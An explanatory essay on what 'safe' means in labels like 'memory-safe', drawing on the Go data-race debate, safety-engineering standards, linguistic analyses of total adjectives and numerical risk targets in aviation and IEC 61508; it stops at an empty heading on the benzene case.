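# Does "safe" mean infallible? What safety belts, safes and safety nets show about naming software and AI properties

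## What is the dispute about the word "safe"?

Engineers use the words "safe" and "safety" to name objects, such as the safety belt, the safety valve and the steel safe, and also technical properties. Programmers call some languages "memory-safe" or "type-safe", and artificial intelligence researchers speak of "safe AI". A safety label is any such name for a product, device or property. The dispute is about whether something that can fail should have a safety label. Critics say that if something called "safe" fails, its name was wrong. Defenders answer that safety belts, safes and safety nets also fail, and nobody proposes to rename them.

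Russ Cox, one of the developers of the programming language Go, wrote in *Off to the Races* (2010) that Go "is defined to be a safe language". He meant that a Go program cannot read past the end of an array, treat data of one type as data of another, or keep using memory that it has released. In the same post he described two ways around these protections. One is a package of routines named "unsafe". The other is a data race, in which one part of a program changes a value while another part is reading it.

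Fifteen years later, Ralf Jung objected to the label in *There is no memory safety without thread safety* (2025). Jung, who proves safety claims about programming languages, published a short Go program with a data race. Go stores certain values as a pair of pointers, one to the data and one to a table for the data's type, and writes them one after the other. One part of Jung's program repeatedly switches such a value between two types while another part reads it. Before long, a read happens between the two writes and gets the data of one type with the table of the other. The program then treats the number 42 as a memory address, tries to read from that address, and crashes. Jung concluded that Go is "strictly speaking, not a memory safe language".

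Cox had already given a partial answer. He wrote that the races matter only to someone who wants to run code from untrusted programmers, and that a hostile programmer could do the same damage more easily with the "unsafe" package. Jung was worried about ordinary programmers, because even experienced ones do not always know that the gap exists, and they depend on their tests happening to hit it. But he grants that safety is "a spectrum" and that Go is much closer to a typical safe language than to C, an older language without such protections.

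Neither man mentions safety belts. Other programmers do, mostly when they defend Rust, a language whose compiler checks a program's use of memory before the program runs. One post on the Rust users' forum, under the heading *TWiR quote of the week*, concedes that seat belts don't stop all traffic deaths but says we have them anyway, so Rust may be worth having even if it is imperfect. Another post under that heading compares programming mistakes to car accidents, whose risk is never zero however carefully one plans. A writer at OSnews compares programmers who refuse memory-safe languages to the drivers who once refused to buckle up. All of these passages defend *using* an imperfect protection. In the argument about names, people extend the comparison to safes and safety nets and draw a conclusion about words. That argument is a stock reply with no particular author.

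### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reply runs as follows.

1. Safety belts, safes and safety nets sometimes fail to prevent the harm that they exist to prevent.
2. People who know this go on using the names and do not regard them as false.
3. So "safe" and "safety" in these names mark a layer of defence (one measure among several, each of which lowers risk and each of which can fail) and do not state a guarantee.
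4. The new technical property resembles the three objects in the respect that matters: it lowers the risk of some harm, and it can fail.
5. Where a word has an accepted use, engineers may extend it to new things that resemble the old ones in the respect that matters.
6. So engineers may call the new property "safe", although it can fail.

Steps 1 to 3 are descriptive claims about how people use safety labels, and evidence about usage could confirm or refute them. The conclusion is a normative claim about how engineers ought to name new things, and only step 5 connects it to the facts about usage.

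Safety belts, safes and safety nets can fail. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, says that "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated". The inference in step 3 is less certain, because it moves from the names of three objects to the meaning of an adjective. A safety belt is a belt *for* safety, which is not obviously the same as a belt that is safe. Step 4 has to be checked separately for each property. For example, Carbon's *Safety*, the terminology page of an experimental programming language, requires a memory-safe language to provide "guaranteed" protection by default and says that mitigation is not enough. A property defined that way differs from a safety belt on the point in dispute, which is whether something called "safe" can fail.

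Step 5 is probably where most of the disagreement lies, because an accepted use can still be a bad one. ISO/IEC define safety to allow some remaining risk, yet they advise drafters to avoid "safe" as a descriptive adjective where it adds no useful information, because readers are likely to take it as an assurance that there is no risk. So one can accept the whole descriptive half of the argument and reject its conclusion. One can also accept the conclusion without the descriptive half, since specialists may stipulate what "safe" will mean in their papers, whatever it means on a car's seat belt.

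There are also intermediate positions. Ryan McDougall (2025), in *What is "Safety"?*, asked the C++ standards committee never to use "safe" or "safety" without a hyphen and a qualifier, as in "type-safety" or "thread-safety". Peter Ladkin (2017), in *"Safe" and "Unsafe" Languages*, came to a similar view from safety engineering. He accepts "type-safe" but doubts that calling a whole language "safe" makes a definite scientific claim. A qualifier identifies which kind of trouble the label is about, but not how firmly that trouble is excluded. The argument from belts and nets is about firmness.

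### Hazard, harm and risk in a steam boiler

Safety engineers have terms for degrees of protection, and the ISO/IEC definitions are easiest to follow using one example, such as a steam boiler. A steam boiler is a closed steel vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. It has a safety valve on top, which a spring holds shut until the pressure passes a set level. The steam then forces the valve open and escapes.

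Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Here that means a scalded attendant or a wrecked building. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the steam under pressure. The steam is a hazard whenever the boiler runs, even if it never causes harm. Jung's crashing program is at most a hazard, because whether the crash harms anyone depends on what the program was controlling.

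Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm once it does. For example, suppose the boiler's pressure control breaks down once in 100 years of running, and that without a valve the boiler then bursts. Suppose also that an attendant is in the room a tenth of the time and cannot escape a burst. Without the valve, the boiler injures its attendant about once in 1,000 years. With a valve that sticks shut one time in 200, it does so about once in 200,000 years.

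The risk that remains after protective measures are taken is called the residual risk. It is acceptable if it does not exceed the tolerable risk, the level that a society accepts in a given context. If the public accepts one such injury in 100,000 boiler-years, this boiler passes with its valve and fails without it. If the public later insists on one in a million, the same boiler fails even with its valve, although the boiler hasn't changed. ISO/IEC expect such shifts and say the tolerable level should be reviewed when better technology becomes affordable.

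The owner could then add a switch that cuts off the fire when the pressure climbs, giving the boiler two layers of defence, the valve and the switch. Software also has layers of defence. In 2025, Google found a memory error in an Android image decoder, in a kind of Rust code that the compiler does not fully check (The Hacker News, 2025). Attackers could not have exploited the error, because Scudo, a separate component that manages the phone's memory, would have blocked the attack. Google fixed the error before it reached a public release and concluded that Rust is one part of a larger defence.

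A guarantee, unlike a layer, is a statement that something never happens in any case covered by stated assumptions. For the boiler, it might be that the pressure never exceeds a certain limit, provided that the valve opens at its set level, nothing blocks the outlet, and steam can leave through the valve at least as fast as the fire produces it. A boiler with a blocked outlet may burst without making this statement false. A guarantee is only as useful as its assumptions are realistic, and much of the dispute over Go is about this. Jung accepts that a Go program without data races will never go wrong in its use of memory, but he thinks "without data races" is too much to assume about real programs.

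### Three things a safety label could mean

A label such as "safe boiler" or "memory-safe language" could mean at least three things: that the thing never fails, that its residual risk is low enough, or that it adds some protection.

"Safe" is used in programming to mean that something never fails. In *Memory Safety Is …*, matklad (2025) quotes a definition on which a run of a program is memory-safe so long as the errors on a list "never occur". matklad thinks this definition is confused because memory safety belongs to implementations of a language, not to runs of a program. Carbon's requirement of guaranteed protection reflects a similar reading of "safe".

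Safety engineering usually uses the low-enough reading. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Ladkin prefers "adequately safe" because he regards safety as a matter of degree. The textbook chapter *Safety*, on building products with machine learning, gives the example of a delivery robot on a pavement. People may accept the robot as safe enough despite its accidents if its makers can show that these are rare and much less frequent than those of human operators. On this reading the boiler with the valve is safe, even though 200,000 of them in service would injure about one attendant a year.

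Under the less strict some-protection reading, a device can be called safe if people are better off with it than without it. The forum posts describe seat belts and Rust this way.

Neither of the last two readings implies the other. If *r*₀ is the risk without a device, *r*₁ is the risk with it, and *t* is the tolerable risk, then the low-enough reading requires *r*₁ ≤ *t* and the some-protection reading requires *r*₁ < *r*₀. Under the stricter limit of one injury in a million boiler-years, the valve cuts the risk by a factor of 200, but the boiler is still not safe enough. A felt toy has a very low risk, but it doesn't protect anyone.

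The readings also need different evidence. One counterexample disproves a claim that something never happens, so Jung's few lines of Go are enough to refute an unconditional guarantee. But they are almost no help in estimating how often real Go programs go wrong, which is what matters on the low-enough reading. The some-protection reading requires a comparison. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2025), a senior Linux kernel developer, offered one when the kernel received its first entry for Rust code in the public catalogue of security flaws. He wrote that Rust is not a "silver bullet" but "sure helps out a lot", and pointed to 159 other entries that day for code in C. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because the kernel contains far more C than Rust.

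If the argument from belts, safes and nets works, it shows that "safe" can legitimately mean "gives some protection", but not that listeners will understand it that way. arc42, a project that catalogues quality requirements for software, lists what different people may expect of a "safe" system. In its examples, a user expects the system never to pose any risk to health, a manager hopes for a minimal risk of lawsuits, among other things, and a developer thinks of compliance with standards. These are sketches, not survey results, but an engineer and a critic could likewise agree on every fact about a product and still disagree about its name because they expect different things of the word "safe".

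### What "fail-safe" means

People often misread "fail-safe" as "unable to fail". A fail-safe design goes into a harmless condition when something in it breaks. The term doesn't imply that failures are impossible, or even rare.

AIChE's *The Principle of Fail-Safe*, a post for chemical engineers, explains fail-safe design with a fairground ride. Children sit in pods at the ends of rotating arms, and oil pressure lifts the pods. The designer first has to decide which condition counts as safe. The pods are safer on the ground, where children are less likely to get hurt and staff can reach them. The designer then sets up the hydraulics so that if the pump stops or a part of the oil valve breaks, the oil drains out and the pods sink. A limit on the speed of the oil keeps them from crashing down. A boiler can work the same way. An electric current holds the fuel supply open against a spring, and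 when the power fails, the spring shuts it and the fire goes out.

The safe condition depends on the purpose. An electric lock on a fire exit should open in a power cut so that people can get out. The lock on a bank's safe should stay shut, and engineers have a separate term, "fail-secure", for that.

Making failures rarer is a different aim from safety, and can work against it. *Safety* takes an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve lets the gas out early, which makes the tank safe even with thinner, less reliable walls.

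The term helps the defenders of imperfect "safe" things somewhat, since it is an established engineering label that assumes failure will happen. But it doesn't fit their own examples very well, because a safety belt that tears stops protecting the passenger and a net that gives way lets the person fall. Among programming languages, Java as Jung describes it is a closer match. A data race in a Java program can produce an outdated value, and the program may then do the wrong thing, but the race cannot make it follow an invalid pointer into arbitrary memory, as a data race in Go can.

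## What does "safe" mean in ordinary English?

People who defend calling imperfect things "safe" draw a conclusion about the adjective from the names of three objects, safety belts, safes and safety nets. Whether that inference holds depends on what "safe" means in everyday speech, where nobody has stipulated a definition. Linguists have studied "safe" together with its opposite, "dangerous", and the two words behave differently.

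### Clean knives and cleared minefields

A clean knife is free of dirt, while a dirty knife only needs to have some dirt on it. The linguist D. A. Cruse pointed out this asymmetry in 1980, and Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, find the same one in "safe" and "dangerous". They class "clean", "healthy" and "safe" as total adjectives, which describe the absence of a bad quality, and "dirty", "sick" and "dangerous" as partial adjectives, which describe its presence. On their analysis, a thing is safe if and only if its danger is no greater than what counts as zero in the context, while the threshold for "dangerous" may lie anywhere on the scale of danger.

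What counts as zero in this definition can vary with the setting. Cruse observed that a knife clean enough for a kitchen may not be clean enough for surgery. Rotstein and Winter add that cloth with no visible spots is clean enough for a dress, but cloth for a bandage must be sterile. So a cook can truthfully call a knife clean even if a surgeon would refuse to use it. If "safe" works the same way, a thing can be safe and still carry a little danger, as long as people in that setting count that amount as none.

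The ISO/IEC definition of safety depends on whether people accept a danger, which is different from treating it as no danger. A patient may accept a dangerous operation because her disease is worse. The risk is tolerable to her, but she would not call the operation safe.

Rotstein and Winter support their analysis with tests, which can be applied to "safe" using the example of a minefield. While soldiers are still removing the last few mines, an officer can say "The field is dangerous, but it is almost safe". Once they have finished, it would be odd to say "The field is safe, but it is almost dangerous". According to Rotstein and Winter, "almost" picks out a short stretch of the scale just before the adjective begins to apply. That stretch always exists before "safe", because a thing can have a very small amount of danger. It usually doesn't exist before "dangerous", because people normally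 assume that anything that is not safe is dangerous. A speaker can create one by describing something in between. Rotstein and Winter's example is a bumpy road that is certainly not safe but that a careful driver could cope with, and some people would accept "almost dangerous" as a description of it.

"Slightly" gives the opposite result. "Slightly dangerous" is ordinary English, but "slightly safe" is odd. "Slightly" picks out a short stretch at the start of an adjective's range, and "safe" has no such stretch if it covers only the single point of zero danger. Some total adjectives accept "slightly", though. People say that a door is slightly closed, or that it is closed but not completely closed. Rotstein and Winter therefore revise their analysis so that zero always marks the threshold for "completely closed", while plain "closed" may start a little earlier. Anyone who says "safe, but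 not completely safe" is using "safe" in this looser way. "Completely safe" is good English, unlike "completely dangerous", and Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, take this as a sign that the scale of safety has a top end.

These tests count against reading "safe" as "gives some protection". If it meant that, people would call a device that gave a little protection "slightly safe", and nobody does. Rotstein and Winter make the same point about "pure", which does not mean "having some degree of purity".

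Total adjectives also resemble the word "all". Rotstein and Winter report the linguist Yoon's observation that if someone asks whether the toys in a nursery are dirty, the answer is yes even if only some are, whereas the answer to whether they are clean is yes only if all are. But a speaker may state an exception, as in "The road is safe except for some very dangerous curves", which Rotstein and Winter accept as good English. "Go is memory-safe except for data races" fits this pattern rather well, and Cox described the exception in the same post in which he called Go safe. People who hear only "Go is memory-safe" have more reason to complain, as they would if someone told them the road was safe without mentioning the curves.

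### What "safer" shows about "safe"

Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, studied how people use "safe", "secure", "risky" and the related nouns in a corpus, a large collection of real texts. They found that the three adjectives often appear in the comparative, as in "safer", and took this as evidence against treating them as "absolute, all-or-nothing concepts". They also found that "safe" and "safety" each have several common senses, which makes a single definition extremely difficult. Specialists mostly define risk as a quantity, but the study found that numerical meanings of the word were rare in everyday language.

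The frequent comparatives are evidence that "safe" has degrees. Kennedy and McNally's example of an adjective without degrees is "extinct", since it is odd to say that dinosaurs are more extinct than spotted owls. Rotstein and Winter treat "safe" as a total adjective, which on their account has a threshold, and people can compare things on either side of it. One dress can be cleaner than another when both are dirty, and a helmet can make motorcycling safer without making it safe.

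People can also compare two things that are both past the threshold. Rotstein and Winter discuss two clean towels, one cleaner than the other, and therefore reject Cruse's idea that "clean" always stands for a single point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* has a similar example with "safe", in which a walker has a choice of three paths, the first safe, the second safer and the third the safest.

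The two findings are compatible. The corpus study rules out a strictly all-or-nothing reading of "safe", and the tests with "almost" and "slightly" suggest that the plain adjective still has a high threshold. Counting comparatives cannot locate that threshold, because one thing can be safer than another without being safe. A more useful measure would be how often people call one thing safer than another that they agree is already safe.

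"Safer" suits the defenders' purpose better than "safe". A layer of defence that lowers the risk makes people safer, however much risk remains. "Rust is safer than C" therefore requires only that Rust carry less risk than C, while "Rust is safe" also depends on how much risk remains.

### Is anything really safe?

The philosopher Peter Unger argued in the 1970s that hardly anything is flat. Lewis (1979) retells the argument in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. You say that the pavement is flat, and Unger gets you to agree that your desk is flatter. But nothing can be flatter than a flat thing, so the pavement is not flat. Unger then finds something flatter than the desk, so the desk is not flat either. He called words like "flat" absolute terms, and he was mainly interested in "certain". If hardly anyone is ever certain of anything, and knowledge requires certainty, then hardly anyone knows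 anything.

One can try the same argument on "safe". Everybody calls a certain footbridge safe, but the path leading up to it is safer. If nothing can be safer than a safe thing, then the bridge is not safe, and neither is the path, because sitting on a sofa is safer than walking on the path.

The weak point is the premise that nothing can be safer than a safe thing. Lewis accepts the corresponding premise for "flat" because "flatter than something that is flat" sounds inconsistent to him. But "This path is safe, but that one is safer" does not sound inconsistent. A test of Unger's, described in Stoutenburg (2017), *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*, also counts against treating "safe" as an absolute term. With an absolute term, "very" means "very nearly", so a very flat surface is very nearly flat, whereas a very bumpy surface is certainly bumpy. A very safe car seems to be safe, not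 just nearly safe. The evidence is therefore mixed, because "safe" behaves like "flat" with "almost" but more like "bumpy" with "very".

A critic of safety labels doesn't need that premise, however, and can just name a way the thing could fail, for example by asking whether a bridge would hold in an earthquake or if a lorry drove onto it. Lewis's reply to Unger also applies here. He holds that every conversation has standards of precision, which speakers change by what they say. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many purposes, but not when someone has just denied that Italy is boot-shaped and pointed out the differences. When Unger says that the desk is flatter than the pavement, he makes small bumps relevant that weren't before. The pavement isn't flat by the new standard, but if you called it flat earlier, that was true when you said it. Lewis compares this to "It is morning", which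 is true when said in the morning even though "It is afternoon" will be true later.

Lewis also noticed that standards are easier to raise than to lower. Raising them seems commendable even when it interferes with what people are trying to do, so the sceptic appears to win the argument. Lewis saw no reason to accept this impression. The same effect may partly explain why critics of safety labels often seem to win. Mentioning one failure is enough to raise the standard, and a defender who then says "safe enough for normal use" sounds evasive, even though the remark may be correct.

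A critic can still be right to raise the standard. Jung was strict about Go because some programmers do not know about the gap. Lewis's reply shows that a claim that is false by a higher standard is not therefore false, but it does not settle which standard suits a given purpose.

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that everyday uses of such words are true. One objection to Unger is that people call floors and table tops flat every day. Stoutenburg replies that people often say false things to good effect. A teacher draws a sloppy figure on the board and calls it a square, knowing that it is not one. Kennedy and McNally similarly suggest that "The theatre is empty", said when a few people have turned up, may be strictly false but close enough to the truth for the occasion. On this view, a person who calls the footbridge safe would be relying on listeners to allow for the inexactness. Rotstein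 and Winter's movable zero would make the statement true.

Both accounts require the listener to have the right context, so the difference between them matters less to someone choosing a name. Readers of a label usually can't object or ask what was meant, as they could in a conversation, and they bring their own standards. Gillian Russell's *Fancy loose talk about knowledge* (2021) defends a view on which whether a knowledge claim is acceptable depends on the context of the person *assessing* it. If "safe" is similar, an engineer could find a label acceptable when a customer would not.

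### What could easily go wrong

People stop calling something "safe" when they learn of some possible failures, but not others. Someone who has called a footbridge safe will probably take it back if a cracked plank is pointed out, and may add that the bridge was never safe. The same person will probably shrug at the mention of meteorites. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has a theory of "safe" that explains the difference. He defends it with two short arguments about ordinary English, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out.

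The first argument is that if somebody shot a man, he was not safe from being shot. This seems valid, but it would not be if "safe" meant "at small risk", because a man whose risk was small may still get shot. The second argument is that if a man was safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, he was safe from being shot. This also seems valid, but it would not be if "safe" meant "at small risk", because small risks add up. If 70 gunmen each have an independent 1 per cent chance of hitting a man, the chance that at least one hits him is about a half.

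In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) concludes that safety has to do with possibility and not with probability. A man is safe from being shot if he could not easily have been shot, that is, if there is no *close* possibility in which he is shot. What actually happens always counts as close, so the first argument is valid. The second is valid because if there is no close possibility in which X, Y, Z or anyone else shoots him, then there is none in which he is shot.

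This is evidence against reading ordinary "safe" as "having a low enough risk", but it is limited because Williamson's examples are about one person on one occasion. General descriptions seem to allow for rare accidents. A road on which one cyclist has died in 50 years may still be a safe road, even though that cyclist turned out not to be safe on it.

Philosophers of knowledge use the same idea in their safety condition. Ernest Sosa, Duncan Pritchard and Williamson defend different versions of the claim that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. At noon, a woman looks at a clock that shows noon but stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is true, but she does not know the time, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes sooner.

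The safety condition requires less than infallibility. An infallible belief could not be false in any possible situation, even one where a scientist keeps the believer's brain in a vat and feeds it false experiences. A safe belief only has to be true in close situations. Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any of these, while Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones. The condition also requires more than high probability. The holder of a lottery ticket can be almost sure that it will lose, but most people deny that she *knows* this before the draw. There is no sharp line between close and remote situations, and Williamson admits that judgements about hard cases depend partly on whether we are already inclined to say that the person knows.

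In *Beware of Safety*, Christian Piller connects the condition with everyday safety procedures, writing that if people follow these properly, things won't go wrong easily. He then criticises the condition as an account of knowledge, but his description fits the footbridge well. A bridge can be safe even if some extraordinary event would make it collapse, but not if an ordinary crowd could bring it down. A critic who reads "safe" this way can object without demanding perfection, by showing that the failure could easily happen. This is roughly what Jung tried to show about data races in Go.

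### Safe for whom, and from what?

Even if "safe" marks a point or region on a scale of danger, the word alone does not specify who or what might be harmed. In *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities*, Fauconnier and Turner (2002) compare "The child is safe", "The beach is safe" and "The shovel is safe". The first would usually mean that nothing will hurt the child, and the last that the shovel will not hurt anyone. They conclude that "safe" prompts the listener to imagine a scenario of danger that suits the noun and the context, and then to understand that the harm is absent. On their account, the word does not assign a property to a thing.

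In compounds with "safe", the noun can name the possible victim, the source of danger or the protector. Fauconnier and Turner (2003), in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, point out that "dolphin-safe" on a can of tuna means that the fishing crew took measures to avoid harming dolphins, the possible victims. In "shark-safe" swimming, the shark is the source of danger and the swimmer is the possible victim. A "child-safe" room is free of the typical dangers for children. If dolphins guarded human divers searching for mines, one could call that "dolphin-safe diving", with the dolphins as protectors.

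To understand a compound like "dolphin-safe," readers need background knowledge as well as the meanings of its two words. A shopper understands "dolphin-safe tuna" because she knows that fishing nets have killed dolphins and that people want to prevent this. Someone who has learned this pattern for endangered animals can easily understand "turtle-safe nets" and "hawk-safe agriculture." Readers also have to supply much of the meaning of "memory-safe" and "thread-safe."

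Compounds such as "dolphin-safe" narrow the claim that something is safe without necessarily weakening it. "Dolphin-safe" doesn't mean that the tuna is good to eat or that the nets spare turtles, but it still means that dolphins aren't harmed. If a crew cut the number of dolphins it killed from 1,000 to 900, its fishing would be *safer* for dolphins, but most shoppers would feel cheated if the can said "dolphin-safe".

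### A belt for safety

A safety belt protects the passenger, who is the possible victim. Its name contains not the adjective "safe" but the noun "safety", which indicates what the belt is for. The noun can also relate to the word after it in other ways, as in "safety hazard", which means a threat to safety. In such compounds, "safety" only connects a thing with the subject of safety, and people work out the connection from what they know about belts and hazards.

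"Safe" is also a noun meaning a strong box for valuables. People can use the word correctly without having a view on how well the box resists burglars.

We can tell these names from the adjective "safe" by checking whether it is a contradiction to say that the thing isn't safe. A mechanic who finds a frayed belt can say "This safety belt is not safe" without contradicting herself. A locksmith can say "This safe is not safe", and a circus manager can say the same of a worn safety net. But "This safe ladder is not safe" is a contradiction, unless the speaker puts the first "safe" in scare quotes or changes its meaning mid-sentence. "This memory-safe language is not memory-safe" is a contradiction for the same reason.

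People still call a safety belt, a safe or a safety net by its name when it fails, because the name describes a kind of object or its purpose. In the same way, a leaking life jacket is still a life jacket, and an empty fire extinguisher is still a fire extinguisher. Since people also keep names that do not contain "safe" or "safety", the habit cannot be evidence that "safe" has a special, tolerant meaning. This is a serious objection to step 3 of the defenders' argument, which takes the three names as evidence for what "safe" means.

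The objection does not show that "safe" means "infallible". Defenders can replace belts, safes and nets with examples that use the adjective, such as safe roads, safe ladders and safe bridges. All of these can fail, and people call them safe without feeling that they have said something false. These examples still support part of the defenders' conclusion, that a thing can be called "safe" even if it could fail.

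The new examples only partly support the argument, though. A net with a large hole in it is still a safety net, and it may well lower the risk to an acrobat, but she would not call it safe. Something is safe only if it leaves no danger that matters in the context. Step 4 therefore sets too low a bar for the word "safe", because it requires only that a new technical property lowers some risk and can fail.

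The original comparison works better for names built like "safety belt". If a compiler inserts a test to stop a program from reading past the end of an array, programmers can call it a "safety check" even if it misses some cases, because the name describes its purpose. In "memory safety", however, "safety" is the main noun, so the phrase describes the protected state rather than a device for reaching it.

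## What do engineers and courts mean by "safe"?

Names like "safety belt" use the noun "safety" to show what a thing is for. ISO/IEC advise standards committees to replace such names where they can. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering" (2014 guide, clause 4.2). The new names still show the purpose, and "slip resistant" also identifies the hazard.

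Clause 4.1 explains their caution. According to ISO/IEC, the general public often misunderstands "safe" as protected from all hazards, when it means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". They offer no evidence about what the public thinks. The linguistic tests suggest that people who expect a "safe" thing to carry no danger that matters are using the word normally.

Clause 4.1 also doesn't quite fit the guide's own definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Suppose a dam above a town has a one-in-10,000 chance of bursting each year. The town is safe by clause 4.1 because the dam is unlikely to cause harm, but the risk may still be intolerable because a burst would kill thousands. Workers who handled asbestos before anyone recognised the hazard were also safe by clause 4.1, but they were not free from intolerable risk. The definition gives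 the more sensible answer in both cases.

The first edition of ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) says that "there can be no absolute safety" and that a product can only be relatively safe. Yet it calls the word "safety" in names like "safety helmet" "not incorrect", only uninformative and likely to mislead. ISO/IEC thus accepted the defenders' point about usage but still advised against the name. In 1999 they told drafters to avoid "safety" and "safe" as descriptive adjectives, without exception. The 2014 advice applies only where the words add no useful information. The 1999 edition also recommended "non-slip" for floors, which became "slip resistant" in 2014, perhaps because "non-slip" sounds like a promise too. The sentence denying absolute safety is gone, but ISO/IEC still say that some risk is inherent in products. The 2014 edition is the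 latest. ISO/IEC had it under review in October 2024 and confirmed it in July 2025.

They don't entirely follow their own advice. They define "inherently safe design" to include product changes that only reduce risks, as well as those that eliminate hazards. A defender of imperfect safety labels could fairly cite that phrase.

### Measuring risk and judging safety

Engineers can estimate how often a model of stepladder injures its users, but further testing can't determine whether that rate is low enough. William Lowrance made this point in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a book based on a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. *Public safety*, Harold Davis's 1976 editorial on the book, says that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and that the public or its representatives must decide whether the risk is acceptable, and therefore whether the thing is safe. In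 1990, ISO/IEC also distinguished evaluating risk, which they called an empirical scientific activity, from judging safety, which depends on the society concerned.

An engineer who calls a ladder safe is reporting both a measurement and a value judgement. A buyer who disagrees can't tell from the word "safe" which of the two to dispute.

The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson (2006) distinguish absolute safety, which means no risk at all, from relative safety. In the encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering*, Hansson explains that relative safety means harm is unlikely but not impossible. He says that everyday speakers often mean absolute safety while engineers can achieve only the relative kind, and he blames this ambiguity for many misunderstandings between experts and the public. The evidence about ordinary English points to a meaning in between, since people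 call a footbridge safe without ruling out a meteorite strike.

Absolute safety may be possible against a named hazard. *Absolute Safety*, a product safety column in *In Compliance Magazine*, concedes that a man in a padded cell could still be hit by a meteor. But if a layer of insulation withstands 3,000 volts and the voltage never goes higher, the insulation will not break down, and the column calls this absolute safety from electric shock. Such a guarantee holds only while its condition is met. When the Golden Gate Bridge turned 50, the authorities closed it to vehicles and let pedestrians in, then realised that the crowd weighed far more than any traffic load. The column even says that the Titanic was unsinkable under the conditions its designers had specified, which allowed for four flooded compartments out of sixteen. Passengers probably did not understand "unsinkable" to include that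 limit.

### When the estimate may be wrong

Möller, Hansson and Peterson argue that safety depends on how likely harm is, how severe it would be, and how uncertain people are about both. Part of their evidence is that engineers often add another barrier even when they estimate that it will almost certainly never be needed.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, defends the habit with the example of an imaginary ship. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. An analyst calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved and recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should reject this recommendation, because the calculations may be wrong.

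A small calculation shows how much this possibility can matter. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion per voyage. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is badly mistaken, in which case the real figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance of sinking is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the analyst's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

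Hansson argues that uncertainty is still a third ingredient of safety, even though the sum turns it back into probability, because engineers seldom have a meaningful number to put in. Nobody knows how often convincing plans for unsinkable ships are wrong, or can count the kinds of failure that no one has thought of.

A harder objection is that if two ships are equally likely to sink but engineers have tested only one, it seems odd to call the other less safe, since people just know less about it. Hansson accepts that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a matter of knowledge, but adds that it leads to better decisions about risk. The disagreement matters little for choosing a name, because on either view the engineer isn't yet entitled to call the untested ship safe.

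### Safety targets in numbers

Aircraft regulators accept a risk of one in a billion hours for each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 such failure conditions, and dividing the objective equally among them gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each.

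Sassofia (2024), a training company that restates European certification guidance, gives the same figure as the upper limit for any catastrophic failure condition. The guidance calls a failure this rare "extremely improbable", which Sassofia explains as meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in all. A failure condition at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average in those hours, so it would probably never happen. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have nine accidents on average.

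Regulators do not rely on probabilities alone. The European guidance tells designers to assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempts certain evacuation equipment from its general requirement on failure probabilities because evacuations differ too much for anyone to determine the probability. It accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. Hansson recommends a similar approach for dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability.

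Other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a limit on dangerous failures. The limits depend on whether the system acts only occasionally, like a switch that shuts off a boiler's burner, or works frequently or continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failing when needed (occasional use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
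|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can work out the level they need from the tolerable risk. The boiler described earlier would injure its attendant once in 1,000 years if nothing protected him. If the public accepts one injury in 100,000 years and the switch is the only protection, it must fail less than once in 100 times, which requires level 2. If the public accepts only one injury in a million years, the switch must fail less than once in 1,000 times, which requires level 3.

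"Safety integrity level 2" is therefore a safety label with a definite meaning that explicitly allows for failure. It describes the switch rather than the boiler, so a level 2 switch can make one boiler safe enough to run but leave another too dangerous.

### The benzene case

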